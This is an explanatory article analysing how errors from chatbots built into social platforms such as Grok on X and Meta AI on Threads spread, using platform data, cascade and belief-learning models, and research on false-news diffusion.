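# Chatbots in Social Feeds: How Far Their Errors Spread and What Limits the Harm

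## How chatbots are built into social platforms and how their errors can spread

Several large social media platforms now have an *embedded assistant*, a chatbot that people can question without leaving the site. X, formerly Twitter, has Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Threads, Meta's rival to X, has Meta AI. An embedded assistant may answer in public, in private or both.

The damage from an embedded assistant's mistake depends partly on where the answer appears. If a chatbot wrongly tells a voter in a private chat that the registration deadline has passed, one person may fail to register. If it gives the same answer under an election post that a million people will see, strangers can also read it, copy it and pass it on. In a real case, five US states sent Musk an open letter in August 2024 asking him to fix X's chatbot after it had shared false information about the coming presidential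 election, according to Space War's *X's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, US officials say* (2024). It remains unclear how often, if ever, showing a chatbot's answers publicly turns an isolated mistake into a false belief that many people hold.

### Posts, impressions and notes

X and Threads work similarly. Users write short posts, and software picks other people's posts for each user's feed, the stream of posts they see when they open the app. Anyone can reply to a post, and a post and its replies form a thread. X's help pages define *mentioning*, or tagging, an account as including its username in a post. A *repost* shares someone else's post with one's own followers.

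An *impression* is one display of a post on someone's screen. A person who scrolls past without reading adds one impression, and a person who sees the same post twice adds two, so impressions tend to overstate how many people read a post. Researchers would rather know a claim's *reach*, the number of people exposed to it, but those who study X mostly have view counts, so they usually use impressions instead.

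Community Notes lets X users correct each other's posts. Registered contributors, and more recently some approved AI writers, submit short notes on potentially misleading posts. Other contributors rate each note, and X displays it under the post only after contributors who usually disagree in their ratings have found it helpful. This rule makes it hard for one political camp to push its notes through, but it also slows the system, and most notes never appear. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about in the spring of 2025. Contributors had written 8,018 notes on these posts, and raters found 18.8% of the notes helpful. For posts that received a helpful note, the median wait for the first one was 21 hours, while Grok's median response time after a user asked was 2.68 minutes.

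### Where the chatbots answer

The most visible way to build an assistant into a social platform is the *public reply*, which the assistant posts in a thread where anyone can read it. X introduced this for Grok on 7 March 2025. A user tags Grok in a post or a reply and the answer appears in the same conversation, as Heise's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* described at the launch. In early August 2025 xAI opened the feature to everyone on X, with tighter limits for non-paying users. *Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last seven days of that month. Grok answered about 62% of such requests over the three months of the study.

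People mostly ask Grok about other people's posts. In the 169,137 exchanges that Bobek and colleagues collected between March and May 2025, 79.8% of requests were replies in an existing thread. Requests for information made up 36.6%, and 17.8% asked Grok to verify a claim, with questions as short as "Is this true?". Mei and colleagues, sampling from August to November 2025, put fact-checking at 21.7%, but the two teams categorized requests differently, so the difference may not be meaningful. A wrong answer therefore often appears in the middle of an argument, under a claim that people have already seen.

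The practice was still common in late 2026. In September, Lead Stories' *Fake New York Post Headlines From Parody Rabbi Account* (2026) described a series of posts on X, each with an apparent screenshot of a newspaper headline and a caption asking Grok whether the story was real. The questions about these fake headlines were bait, which shows that people who tag a chatbot do not always want to know the answer. In November, Landymore (2026), in *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi*, reported on a Grok answer on X that criticised the chatbot's owner.

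Meta began testing the same thing on Threads in May 2026, in Argentina, Malaysia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. Users there with public accounts can tag @meta.ai and get a text-only answer, and Social Media Today noted that anyone in the app can also find all the answers on the @meta.ai profile. Users can mute the account or hide its replies under their own posts, as Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?* reported at the launch, but they cannot block it. According to The Next Web's *Meta AI arrives in Threads DMs for all users worldwide* (2026), Meta AI also publishes its own posts, unprompted, in the test countries' feeds. Meta was still running the public version as a test on 27 July 2026.

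On that same day Meta opened a private version to Threads users everywhere, who can send Meta AI a post, link or video in a direct message and ask follow-up questions. According to Engadget's *All Threads users can now DM Meta AI*, Meta said it did this because users wanted context without having to share their conversations publicly. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp already had something similar. In September 2026 Meta added Muse, a personal assistant. *Meta launches Muse personal AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes it as a free app and an in-stream chatbot that answers questions and helps with purchases. On X, a button at the top right of every post also opens a private chat window, in which Grok explains the post only to the person who clicked. Users can therefore ask the same chatbot the same question about a post in public or in private, and a platform that wanted fewer public errors could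 steer them towards the private window.

Platforms also publish AI-written text that no user has requested. X uses Grok to write short descriptions of trending topics, which Social Media Today observed "haven't always been accurate". During the solar eclipse of April 2024, Grok turned users' jokes into the headline "Sun's Odd Behavior: Experts Baffled". Threads began listing trending topics in the United States in February 2024, later added an AI-written summary to each, and in May 2026 extended the feature to Japan, Vietnam, Taiwan and Brazil. Meta keeps some human oversight of the list, which Social Media Today described as a way to keep out topics that break the platform's rules, a separate task from checking the summaries for accuracy.

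### Four routes from one error to many people

A chatbot's error can spread in two ways. In a *broadcast*, many people get the claim directly from one source. In a *cascade*, people who have seen the claim expose others to it, who may expose others in turn.

The simplest way for a chatbot's error to spread is by broadcast, when many people read the same reply. The thread's traffic limits how many people see it. Most public replies get a few dozen impressions at best, so broadcast matters mainly in the rare thread that attracts many readers. A faulty trend summary spreads the same way but has wider exposure from the start, because the platform shows it to everyone who looks up what is trending.

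An error can also spread because many people ask the same question and get the same wrong answer. If a hundred people ask a hundred different neighbours about a registration deadline, the neighbours' wrong answers will probably differ, but if they all ask one model, they may all get the same wrong date. This is *correlated error*, in which the same mistake appears in many answers because they come from one model or rely on the same sources. Chatbots from different companies can also share an error. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims then circulating online, and more than one repeated misinformation, both before and after Full Fact published its own checks.

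Correlated error is also a form of broadcast, made up of separate answers that may have one reader each. View counts on individual replies don't measure this spread, which can happen just as well in private chats. At 7.1 million requests a week and a 62% response rate, Grok would post about 4.4 million replies a week. If one in ten thousand of those gave the same wrong answer to the same question, about 440 people a week would receive it, even if no reply went viral.

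When people repost or screenshot a chatbot's false answer, it spreads in a cascade, with each round of exposures leading to the next. The usual measure of a cascade's strength is the *reproduction number*, R, the average number of new exposures that one exposure causes. If R is 0.5, a thousand initial exposures lead to 500 more, then 250, and so on, until the cascade dies out at about 2,000 in all. If R is above 1, each round is larger than the one before until the claim runs short of new people to reach. R can reach 1 even if few viewers share the claim. If each person who shares it shows it to 200 others, one sharer in every 200 viewers is enough. Screenshots also separate the answer from its thread, so their impressions are not included in the count for the original reply, and a correction posted in the thread will not reach people who saw only the screenshot.

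The last route is a *feedback loop*, in which a chatbot's later answers draw on an earlier error, either because the model finds it in a search or because it has become training material. According to X's help page about Grok, the chatbot can search public posts on X and the wider web when it answers a question. X may also pass public posts and users' exchanges with Grok to xAI for training, though users can opt out. The same page warns that Grok may confidently give incorrect information. Search can return an error as soon as someone posts it, while training can return it only in a later model. Meta has built a comparable channel on Facebook. In June, Stacked Marketer's *Facebook uses AI mode to answer user questions* (2026) reported that an AI mode in Facebook search now composes answers from public posts, Groups and short videos.

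A feedback loop is a kind of cascade in which the model is one of the links. Each time the error returns to the model, the model broadcasts it to everyone who asks. It is much less clear how often this happens. X's help page shows only that such loops are possible. The Full Fact test comes closer to showing that they occur, because it found chatbots repeating false claims that were already circulating. But it tested for false claims from the internet at large, and a chatbot repeating its own earlier mistake, or another chatbot's, is a more specific case.

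### Counting the harm

Exposure alone harms nobody. To compare a private error with a public one, or an error on X with one on Threads, it helps to split the harm into parts:

harm ≈ exposures × share who believe × cost of acting on the belief − what correction undoes

The number of people misled by a wrong answer to the voter's question depends on how many people ask and how many others see the reply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of the people who ask a chatbot believe its answer, that 2% of those who merely pass the answer in a thread believe it, and that each impression is a different person. A private answer then misleads 0.5 people on average. A public reply with 44 impressions, the median that Bobek and colleagues found, misleads about 0.9 more, for a total of about 1.4, nearly three times as many as a private answer. A rare popular reply with 50,000 impressions misleads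 about 1,000 people, or two thousand times as many as a private answer. A repeated private error falls between the two kinds of public reply: if the 440 people from the earlier arithmetic each ask separately, 220 are misled. Other assumptions would change these figures, especially the 2%, which is a guess and affects the results most.

The share who believe should include only people whose minds the answer changed. Many public replies appear under posts that were already false, and some readers believed the claim before the chatbot wrongly confirmed it. The reply's effect should therefore be measured against the same thread without the reply. The harm from a false belief varies even more, from almost none for a wrong film release date to possible death for a wrong dose of medicine. Of the exchanges that Bobek and colleagues classified, 35.5% touched on entertainment, 38.0% on politics and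 8.7% on health, with some counted in more than one category. A good part of Grok's errors on X therefore probably concern things on which nobody will act.

The benefit of a correct reply can be calculated in the same way as the harm of a wrong one. A reply that correctly calls a rumour false does good in proportion to the number of people who see it, the share of them who stop believing the rumour or never start, and the harm they avoid. An assistant that makes some mistakes may still leave a thread's readers with fewer false beliefs than they would otherwise have had. Whether Grok does so depends on how often it is right and on whom people believe.

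Correction, the last term, has to reach the people who saw the error before they act on it. It doesn't help a voter who learns the true deadline a day after it has passed. Even a correction that arrives in time and that people accept may not undo all the damage, because a false claim tends to keep influencing their reasoning (the *continued-influence effect*). On X, a chatbot can answer long before a Community Note appears, whether its answer is right or wrong. Requests to verify a claim come a median of six hours after the original post, and the first helpful Community Note comes about fifteen hours after that. Until then, Grok's reply may be the only verdict in the thread, and readers have no note to check it against.

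## What mathematical models and simulations predict

Nobody can rerun a week on X without Grok to see what would change, so researchers use models instead. The models show how large each quantity would have to be for one wrong answer to mislead many people, but not how large it actually is, and nobody has good measurements of most of these quantities.

### Reposts of a single reply

Reposting is the easiest part to model. In a *branching process*, each exposure leads to a random number of further ones, independently of all the others, and the reproduction number R is the average. For a seed of N exposures and an R below 1,

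expected total exposures = N / (1 − R)

The median public reply from Grok gets 44 impressions. With R at 0.5, reposts bring the expected total to 88. With R at 0.9 the total is 440, and at 0.95 it is 880, so when R is close to 1, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the predicted total.

Outcomes vary widely around these averages. Suppose that each repost shows the reply to 200 people and that one viewer in 400 reposts it, which makes R 0.5. The chance that none of the first 44 viewers reposts the reply, so that it stops at 44 exposures, is then 90%. The remaining 10% of replies reach about 470 exposures on average. Hardly any reply ends up near the overall average of 88, and an observer who followed five replies would more likely than not see none of them spread.

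Real cascades fit a branching process fairly well. In *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter*, Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2020) reconstructed 7,736 retweet cascades about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage and 39,547 cascades of links from October 2010. Once a cascade was under way, the average number of further retweets per retweet stayed roughly constant from one generation to the next, as it should in a branching process, at 0.46 for the referendum and 0.90 for the links. If sharers in each generation have audiences of similar size, R for exposures takes the same values. Both are below 1, so cascades of either kind would die out.

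Those two figures come from data that left out every post that nobody retweeted, and the sample of links also favoured large cascades. A chatbot's reply usually has few viewers, so its chance of a first repost probably matters more than anything that happens later.

Gleeson and colleagues also compared two models of retweeting. In the first, every user is equally likely to pass on a given post. In the second, attention is limited, so someone who follows 1,000 accounts is a tenth as likely to pass on any one post as someone who follows 100. The second model fitted the data better. R therefore depends partly on how full the audience's feeds are, and a wrong answer that would spread on a quiet day could die out on a busy one.

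Gleeson and colleagues mention earlier work in which an ordinary branching process did not fit the reply threads under celebrities' tweets. A chatbot's answer is itself a reply, so the formula should describe its reposts and screenshots better than the replies beneath it. *The impact of effective participation in stopping misinformation* (2023), which applied branching processes to 2,308 Twitter propagation trees, recommends them only for the first stages of a cascade. Later, many of the people a repost reaches have already seen the claim.

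### The same mistake in many answers

Suppose that 10,000 people ask a chatbot the same question, each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and nobody reposts the answers. The expected number of people who get a wrong answer is 1,000, whether the errors are independent or shared. If the errors are independent, the actual number will almost always fall between 900 and 1,100. If they are fully shared, there is a 90% chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 10% chance that all 10,000 do.

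Asking a chatbot again helps only if its errors are independent. If they are, a voter who got a wrong registration deadline has a 90% chance of getting the right one on the second try, and the majority of three answers is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If the errors are fully shared, the second answer repeats the first, and the voter may take this as confirmation. Asking a friend who used the same chatbot doesn't help either.

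Most real cases lie between the two. If the correlation between errors is c, a person whose first answer was wrong has a 0.1 + 0.9c chance of getting a second wrong answer, or 55% when c is 0.5. Even a weak correlation makes the total number of wrong answers much less predictable. When c is 0.1, the standard deviation of that total, which measures how far it typically differs from the expected 1,000, rises from 30 to about 950.

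For the same expected number of wrong answers, shared errors do more harm than independent ones if the harm grows faster than the number of people misled, as when wrong deadlines all fall in one close election. It makes no difference whether errors are shared if each person's harm doesn't depend on how many others are misled. Shared errors also remove a source of correction, since with independent errors nine neighbours in ten would have the right date and could correct someone who didn't. But somebody is more likely to notice a mistake that 10,000 people have received, and the company can fix it in one place.

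In 2021, Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled what happens when institutions score people with the same rule. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result, a shared rule can look like the best choice to each institution and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would, because its failures coincide. The same logic applies to people who consult one chatbot.

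Switching to another company's chatbot may not make errors independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models. Such figures need a baseline, however, because two models that both fail on hard questions and succeed on easy ones will agree more than chance predicts even if neither depends on the other (*The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, 2026).

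### People who average one another's beliefs

Neither calculation deals with what people do when they hear conflicting things. The usual starting point for that is *DeGroot learning*, which the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974. Each person begins with a numerical belief, and in every round replaces it with a weighted average of the beliefs of the people they pay attention to:

p(t) = T p(t−1)

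Here p(t) is the list of everyone's beliefs in round t, and T is a table of the weight each person gives to every other person. As long as chains of attention connect everyone (and beliefs don't cycle forever), the whole population ends up agreeing. People in the model are naive in that they count a source three times if three friends repeat it.

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, worked out when the agreed belief is also true. They assume that people start with independent, unbiased guesses. The final consensus is an average of those guesses, weighted by each person's influence. As the population grows, the consensus approaches the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks to zero. If everyone listens only to one person, they all converge on that person's first guess, however wrong. A small group can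 also keep the consensus away from the truth if everyone else gives it at least some minimum of attention, even indirectly.

A popular chatbot easily fails this condition. Suppose that everyone gives it 5% of their attention, and that in each round its answer moves halfway towards the population's average belief. The chatbot's first answer then makes up 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%, of the final consensus, whether the population is a thousand or a hundred million. No ordinary user keeps a share that large in a large population. If the chatbot's answer never moves, everyone else keeps drifting towards it until it makes up the whole consensus.

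That last result shows how much the model leaves out. A voter can look up the deadline on an official website, and one such check corrects an error better than many rounds of averaging. A voter who reads 5 October in one place and 9 October in another also wouldn't average the two and conclude that the deadline is the 7th. DeGroot learning makes more sense when the number being averaged is a person's confidence that a claim is true.

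The order in which people form their beliefs also affects the outcome. In *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017), people form beliefs one after another instead of all at once, and the early ones have more influence than they would under DeGroot learning. Making the network denser can then change the chance that the population gets the answer right, which it doesn't do in large DeGroot networks. Grok replies quickly, but people usually ask it to check a post hours after the post appeared, so its answer comes early only for people who arrive later.

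### A chatbot that learns from its own users

In the example above the chatbot's answer moved with its users' beliefs, which closes a loop. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study this loop by adding an "AI aggregator" to DeGroot learning. In each round, three things happen:

m(t) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ(t)

a(t+1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) m(t)

pᵢ(t+1) = (1 − βᵢ) Σ Tᵢⱼ pⱼ(t) + βᵢ a(t)

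The first line computes the training data, m, by averaging people's beliefs with training weights wᵢ. The second updates the AI's output, a, which changes slowly when ρ is close to 1 and almost matches the latest data when ρ is close to 0. In the third, each person combines what they hear from others with the AI's output, which gets a weight of βᵢ. Everyone still reaches a consensus. Acemoglu and colleagues define the learning gap as the distance between this consensus and the plain average of all the initial guesses, which is the best estimate possible with the available information.

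Even without AI, there can be a gap between a group's share of the population and its influence. Suppose one group is twice as large as another, and any two people are five times as likely to be in contact if they belong to the same group. The larger group has 67% of the people, but DeGroot learning gives its initial guesses 76% of the weight because its members keep hearing one another. An AI with well-chosen training weights could correct this, but in practice its developer won't know exactly how segregated the network is or how heavily each group relies on the AI. The question is whether any training weights narrow the gap across the whole range of plausible cases.

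Whether the AI improves learning depends on how quickly it updates. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a range of training weights improves learning in every case if ρ is above a threshold, where the AI updates slowly, but essentially none do if ρ is below it. An AI that updates quickly absorbs beliefs already distorted by group reinforcement and its own earlier output, then feeds them back to the population. In the paper's formula, as updating slows towards a standstill, the consensus approaches the AI's first reading of the population's beliefs, taken before people talked to each other.

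The theorem's proof requires fairly strong segregation, and a fast AI may still help in a particular network. Lopsided training data can do damage whatever the AI's speed. If both groups rely on the AI equally and the larger is twice the size of the smaller, the AI always worsens learning once the larger group supplies more than 80% of the training weight. Shifting weight towards the smaller group helps only when segregation is moderate. It overcorrects when segregation is low, and when segregation is high, the groups talk too little to pull the consensus back.

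The second main result compares one global aggregator with several local ones. Each local aggregator covers a single topic and learns from the group with first-hand information on it, which also relies on that aggregator more than the other group does. Under these conditions, local aggregators improve learning on every topic compared with having none, and replacing them with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one topic. For the voter, the comparison would be between a tool that learns from each state's election officials and one that blends what everybody in the country believes about deadlines. Much of the local tool's advantage depends on the assumption that its designer knows who is well informed, and a local aggregator that learned from a confident but mistaken group would not have that advantage.

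This model has a larger gap when it comes to how a chatbot's own mistakes spread, because its AI never makes any. The AI starts with no opinion and only reweights what people already believe. Slow updating keeps users' biases out of the AI, but if the AI started with an error, slow updating would also preserve that error. If everyone gave the AI 5% of their attention, its initial error would make up 9% of the consensus when ρ is 0.5 and 83% when ρ is 0.99.

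### When errors grow without limit

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, do let the AI introduce errors, and they ask when those errors die out and when they feed on themselves. They track two numbers. One is the average *distortion* in society, meaning how far people's beliefs are from the truth, and the other is the distortion in the AI's output. In each round,

society's next distortion = m × society's distortion + b × the AI's distortion

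the AI's next distortion = γ × the AI's distortion + (1 − γ) × society's distortion

with

m = (1 − δ)(1 − μ)α and b = (1 − δ)μ(1 − κ)

The amplification factor α is how much distortion grows or shrinks as people pass information on. AI supplies a share μ of people's information. Checking and forgetting remove a share δ of all distortion in each round, and a regulator or platform filters out a share κ of the AI's error before anyone sees it. γ is the weight given to older training data. Distortion dies out if m + b is below 1 and grows without limit if it is above 1. As long as the AI learns anything from society, γ affects only the speed, so retraining less often delays the outcome without changing it.

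With α = 1.2, δ = 0.1, μ = 0.2 and no filter, m is 0.864 and b is 0.18. Their sum is 1.044, which is above 1, so errors grow. Bringing the sum down to 1 requires filtering about 24% of the AI's error. The growth is slow, with distortion taking about 40 rounds to double when γ is 0.9, but Bos and Bosi don't say how long a round lasts.

It would be natural to conclude that the AI caused the instability and the filter cured it. But without any AI the sum in this example is α(1 − δ) = 1.08, which is higher. The reason is easiest to see with the terms regrouped:

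m + b = (1 − δ) × [(1 − μ)α + μ(1 − κ)]

The bracket is a weighted average of α, the factor for information from other people, and 1 − κ, the factor for information from the AI. The AI factor can never exceed 1. When α is above 1, a larger share of AI always lowers this average, because the network enlarges errors while the AI passes them on at their original size or smaller.

| Share of information from AI (μ) | m + b without a filter | AI error to filter for stability |
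|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.080 | no filter can help |
| 0.1 | 1.062 | 68.9% |
| 0.2 | 1.044 | 24.4% |
| 0.4 | 1.008 | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.990 | none |

In this example, raising the AI's share to half makes the system stable without a filter. More generally, the sum can exceed 1 only if α(1 − δ) does, and then errors would grow without limit even without the AI.

Bos and Bosi draw the opposite policy lesson and recommend stricter filtering as people rely on AI more. They state that the required filtering rises with the AI's share wherever the network is stable without AI. The algebra behind this claim is correct, but in that region the formula for required filtering gives negative values, which means no filtering is needed. With α = 1.05 and δ = 0.1, for instance, the value rises from −36% at μ = 0.2 to −17% at μ = 0.5. Where the formula gives a positive value, the required filtering falls as μ rises,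 as the table shows.

Bos and Bosi's advice can still be defended on other grounds, including the level of error rather than its growth. They also consider an AI with constant error, which suits a chatbot that keeps making new mistakes. Society's distortion then settles at b / (1 − m) times the AI's. With α = 1 and δ = 0.1, that multiple is 0.64 when μ is 0.2 and 0.82 when μ is 0.5. In this case, more reliance on AI means more error, and filtering lowers it in proportion, even though the error doesn't keep growing.

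The other argument is that people may stop checking. In an extension, Bos and Bosi assume that checking becomes less worthwhile as AI content becomes more common and less accurate, so δ falls as μ rises. That could make a stable system unstable, but only if α is already above 1. Both arguments depend on facts about people that can't be derived from the equations.

### Models that write from each other's articles

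Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, used language models instead of equations. Liu chose 12 facts, made a false version of each and had four models (Kimi-K2.6 and the "Flash" versions of GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek-V4.1) write short articles for a general audience over five rounds. For each fact, two instances of each model wrote in parallel. Each instance received 12 items per round, six of which gave the false version and two the true one.

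From the third round on, Liu split each run into two branches. In one, two of the 12 items were the articles the writers had produced in the previous round. In the other, outside material with the same word budget replaced those articles. Everything else was identical, so the difference between the branches measures the effect of recirculating the models' own writing.

In the last round, 92 of the 96 articles in the recirculating branch contained the complete false claim, compared with 85 of 96 in the other branch, a rise of 7.29 percentage points (95% interval 2.08 to 13.54). The number of articles that endorsed the claim fell from 22 to 14, or by 8.33 percentage points, but this fall may be due to chance because its interval runs from −22.92 to +6.25. When a second language model graded the same articles, the changes were in the same directions.

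For example, NASA held a briefing about Mars in Washington, but the false version put it in Houston. An article might report that "most community posts place the event in Houston" and that others say Washington. The article endorses neither location, but the next writer still reads that most posts name Houston. In the voter's case, a chatbot that wrote "some users say that registration has closed" would sound careful but still keep the false claim circulating.

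Kimi produced six of the seven additional articles with the false claim and Qwen produced the seventh, while GLM and DeepSeek didn't change. This is partly because the other three models had little room to rise, since at least 22 of their 24 articles contained the claim without any recirculation. Feeding a model six false items for every two true ones was enough to get the claim into its articles.

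Liu then tested whether the false details in the recirculated articles were responsible by replacing them with vague wording. For example, "Place the event in Houston" became "place it in one location". The edit made almost no difference. Across the 12 facts, 35 of 48 new articles included the false claim without explicitly rejecting it before the edit, and 36 of 48 did after it. In a second run, the count was 36 both before and after. In the Mars case, a new article still named Houston because the outside items mentioned it.

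This null result means that cleaning up a chatbot's output does little while other sources keep supplying the error. It is weak evidence about errors that the chatbot invented and for which its own articles are the only source, because Liu's false claims all came from outside. The edit also left more than half of the recirculated articles unchanged, either because they contained no suitable detail or because the checks rejected the edit. This would have diluted any effect.

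### How well the assumptions fit a live platform

DeGroot learning and both AI models built on it are linear, so doubling an initial error doubles it at every later step. Linearity also allows distortion to grow forever in Bos and Bosi's equations, although real people can't become more than completely convinced of a false deadline. Bos and Bosi present the equations as an approximation for beliefs close to the truth. The equations may therefore show whether a small error starts to grow, but not how many people end up believing it.

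Nonlinear models make different kinds of predictions. In *Learning Whom to Trust*, Bontemps and Banerjee (2026) simulate people who choose repeatedly between two options, learn from the results and give more weight to neighbours who seem confident. With little social influence, they learn slowly. Moderate influence speeds up correction, but strong influence can lock the whole group into an early, confident mistake. A chatbot that states wrong answers confidently might have the same effect as a confident neighbour, although Bontemps and Banerjee don't model one. Their simulated people also get constant feedback on their choices, whereas a voter given the wrong deadline finds out only once, after missing the real one.

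Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a threshold exists but don't estimate ρ or β for any real system, and Bos and Bosi don't measure α, μ or δ. The closest figures to a value for α(1 − δ) are the retweet figures of 0.46 and 0.90, which would put Twitter on the stable side. But they measure retweets rather than beliefs, and they date from 2015 and 2010, long before Grok.

Spiro tested whether people absorb the models' errors, using 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. He checked whether the community's forecasts moved towards those of language models after the launch by more than the truth would explain, and detected no such shift. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and skilled forecasters are among the people least likely to copy a chatbot.

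Retraining is the assumption that fits worst. In both AI models the feedback loop runs through training data, but Grok can search public posts while it is writing an answer. This loosely resembles very fast updating, for which Acemoglu and colleagues find no reliable benefit. However, a search picks out a few posts instead of averaging everyone's beliefs, and it may find the election office's own page. An error that enters through search can also disappear as soon as someone deletes the post, while one that enters through training lasts until the next model.

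The branching arithmetic suits this kind of loop better. Suppose that after a chatbot posts a wrong answer, 30 more people ask about the same claim. If its search returns the earlier answer in one case out of ten, and the chatbot repeats the mistake in half of those cases, each wrong answer causes 30 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.5 more. The loop sustains itself as long as people keep asking at that rate. If only 10 more people ask, each wrong answer causes 0.5 more, and the loop fades. The calculation should count only wrong answers that the earlier post caused. If the chatbot would have made the same mistake anyway, that is correlated error. Telling the two apart requires a comparison like Liu's, with the earlier answer present in one branch and absent in the other.

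## How false claims spread between users

The models do not show how readily people would pass on a chatbot's mistake. The best available baseline is research measuring how people share false claims written by other people.

### True and false news on Twitter

The best-known evidence comes from *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), which traced about 126,000 cascades on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. A cascade is a tweet and all its retweets, so a rumour that ten people tweet separately makes ten cascades. About 3 million people had tweeted or retweeted the stories more than 4.5 million times. The researchers searched for English-language replies that linked to a fact-check, then collected the tweet each reply answered and all its retweets. They classified the stories as true or false using the verdicts of six fact-checking organisations, including Snopes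 and PolitiFact, which agreed with one another 95% to 98% of the time.

False stories spread further and faster than true ones. True stories rarely spread to more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely spread to between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people and about 20 times as long to form a chain of ten retweets. Their chains never got beyond ten, while the longest false chains passed 19. The gaps were largest for political news. These figures count only people who tweeted or retweeted a story, so many more must have seen it.

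False news spread more than true news on Twitter, even though the people who spread it had fewer followers, were less active and were newer to the site. After adjusting for such differences between the users who first posted the stories, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that users were 70% more likely to retweet a falsehood than a true story. Bots sped up true and false stories about equally, so they don't explain the difference.

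The sample included only tweets that someone had answered with a link to a fact-check, so it probably left out dull falsehoods and undisputed truths. As a check, three students judged 13,240 other cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered, and the results were nearly the same. But an algorithm designed to detect rumours had picked those cascades, so they may be weak evidence about ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong registration deadline.

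Counting by cascade can also understate the reach of true rumours. They were more likely than false ones to start more than 1,000 separate cascades, so a true story could reach a large audience through many small ones. An earlier study of about 4,000 Facebook rumours, by Friggeri and colleagues, found that true rumours averaged more shares than false ones. Vosoughi and colleagues give that study less weight because it was smaller and missed the rise of false news after 2013.

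### Broadcasts and chains

Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, proposed a measure of whether a post spread mostly by broadcast or through long chains of reposts. They draw each cascade as a tree, with a link between each person who shared the post and the person they got it from. *Structural virality* is the average distance between two people in the tree:

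structural virality = sum of the distances between all pairs / number of pairs

Suppose a cascade has five people, which makes ten pairs. If one person posts and the other four repost directly, the tree is a star. The author is one link from each reposter, and the six pairs of reposters are two links apart. The distances add up to 16, so structural virality is 16/10, or 1.6. If each person instead reposts from the previous one, the tree is a chain, the distances add up to 20, and structural virality is 2.0. The gap widens quickly with size. For 100 people, the chain scores 33.7, while the star scores 1.98 and would stay below 2 at any size.

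Real cascades vary just as much. *Anger makes fake news viral online*, a 2020 study of the Chinese platform Weibo, describes a true news item that spread to 630 accounts with a structural virality of about 2, almost a pure broadcast. Another true item spread to only 102 accounts but had a structural virality of 7.1.

Goel and colleagues measured about a billion cascades of links to videos, pictures, news stories and petitions posted on Twitter between July 2011 and June 2012. The popular cascades ranged in shape from a star to a long branching tree, but most were closer to a star. Even among pictures and videos with at least 10,000 reposts, median structural virality was below 3. For petitions it was between 7 and 8, perhaps because few accounts with huge audiences promote them. Larger cascades were hardly more structurally viral than smaller ones, and the size of a post's largest single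 broadcast best predicted its popularity.

False posts on X in 2023 spread both through direct reposts of the original and through chains of users reposting from one another. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked posts that received a Community Note. These posts averaged 1,975 reposts. The widest level of the repost tree, usually the direct reposts of the original, averaged 1,388, and the longest chain averaged about 16 reposts.

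### Comparing cascades of the same size

False cascades on Twitter were larger than true ones, and larger cascades tend to be deeper and broader because they include more people. The greater depth of false cascades might therefore have had nothing to do with their being false. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, tested this by sampling true and false cascades of the same sizes from the data of Vosoughi and colleagues. The differences in shape almost entirely disappeared, but those between petitions, news, pictures and videos remained after the same matching. Ugander explained in Stanford University's *How do you beat fake news?* that a false story is more likely than a true one to reach 100 people, but when both do, they get there in much the same way.

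*What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, a set of talk slides by Juul, explains that a higher reproduction number makes large cascades more common in simple epidemic models. Among cascades of the same size, however, the reproduction number doesn't affect how likely each shape is. If people share true and false news in the same way but share false news more readily, false cascades will be larger but will look the same as true cascades of equal size. The slides suggest that size also explains the difference in speed between true and false cascades.

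The main finding of Vosoughi and colleagues therefore still holds in a simpler form. People pass on false stories at a higher rate than true ones, which mostly explains why false stories spread deeper and more broadly. A platform rule that slowed long chains of sharing would slow true stories of the same size just as much.

The cascades of true and false rumours may still differ in shape, even when they are the same size. In *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media*, Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2022) looked at individual retweets instead of whole cascades. With cascade size held constant, false rumours drew more retweets than true ones, and the gap was larger further down the chain.

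However, researchers partly have to guess how far down the chain a retweet sits, because Twitter's data link every retweet to the original author, not to the account the person got it from. Vosoughi and colleagues used a method that assumes people retweet only accounts they follow, although about half of what X now shows in its "For you" feed comes from accounts the user doesn't follow. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, reconstructed 28,062 of the same cascades under nine other sets of assumptions. For cascades of more than about 100 people, two reconstructions of the same cascade typically shared less than a fifth of their links, and depth, breadth and structural virality changed with the method. The total number of retweets doesn't depend on these assumptions, which is another reason to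 trust the finding about size more than the findings about shape.

### A few posts get most of the attention

Most posts spread very little. In the data from Goel and colleagues, the average cascade had 1.3 people in it, including the author, and only about one in 4,000 reached 100 people. Among 1,000 such posts, there would be a 22% chance of at least one spreading that far.

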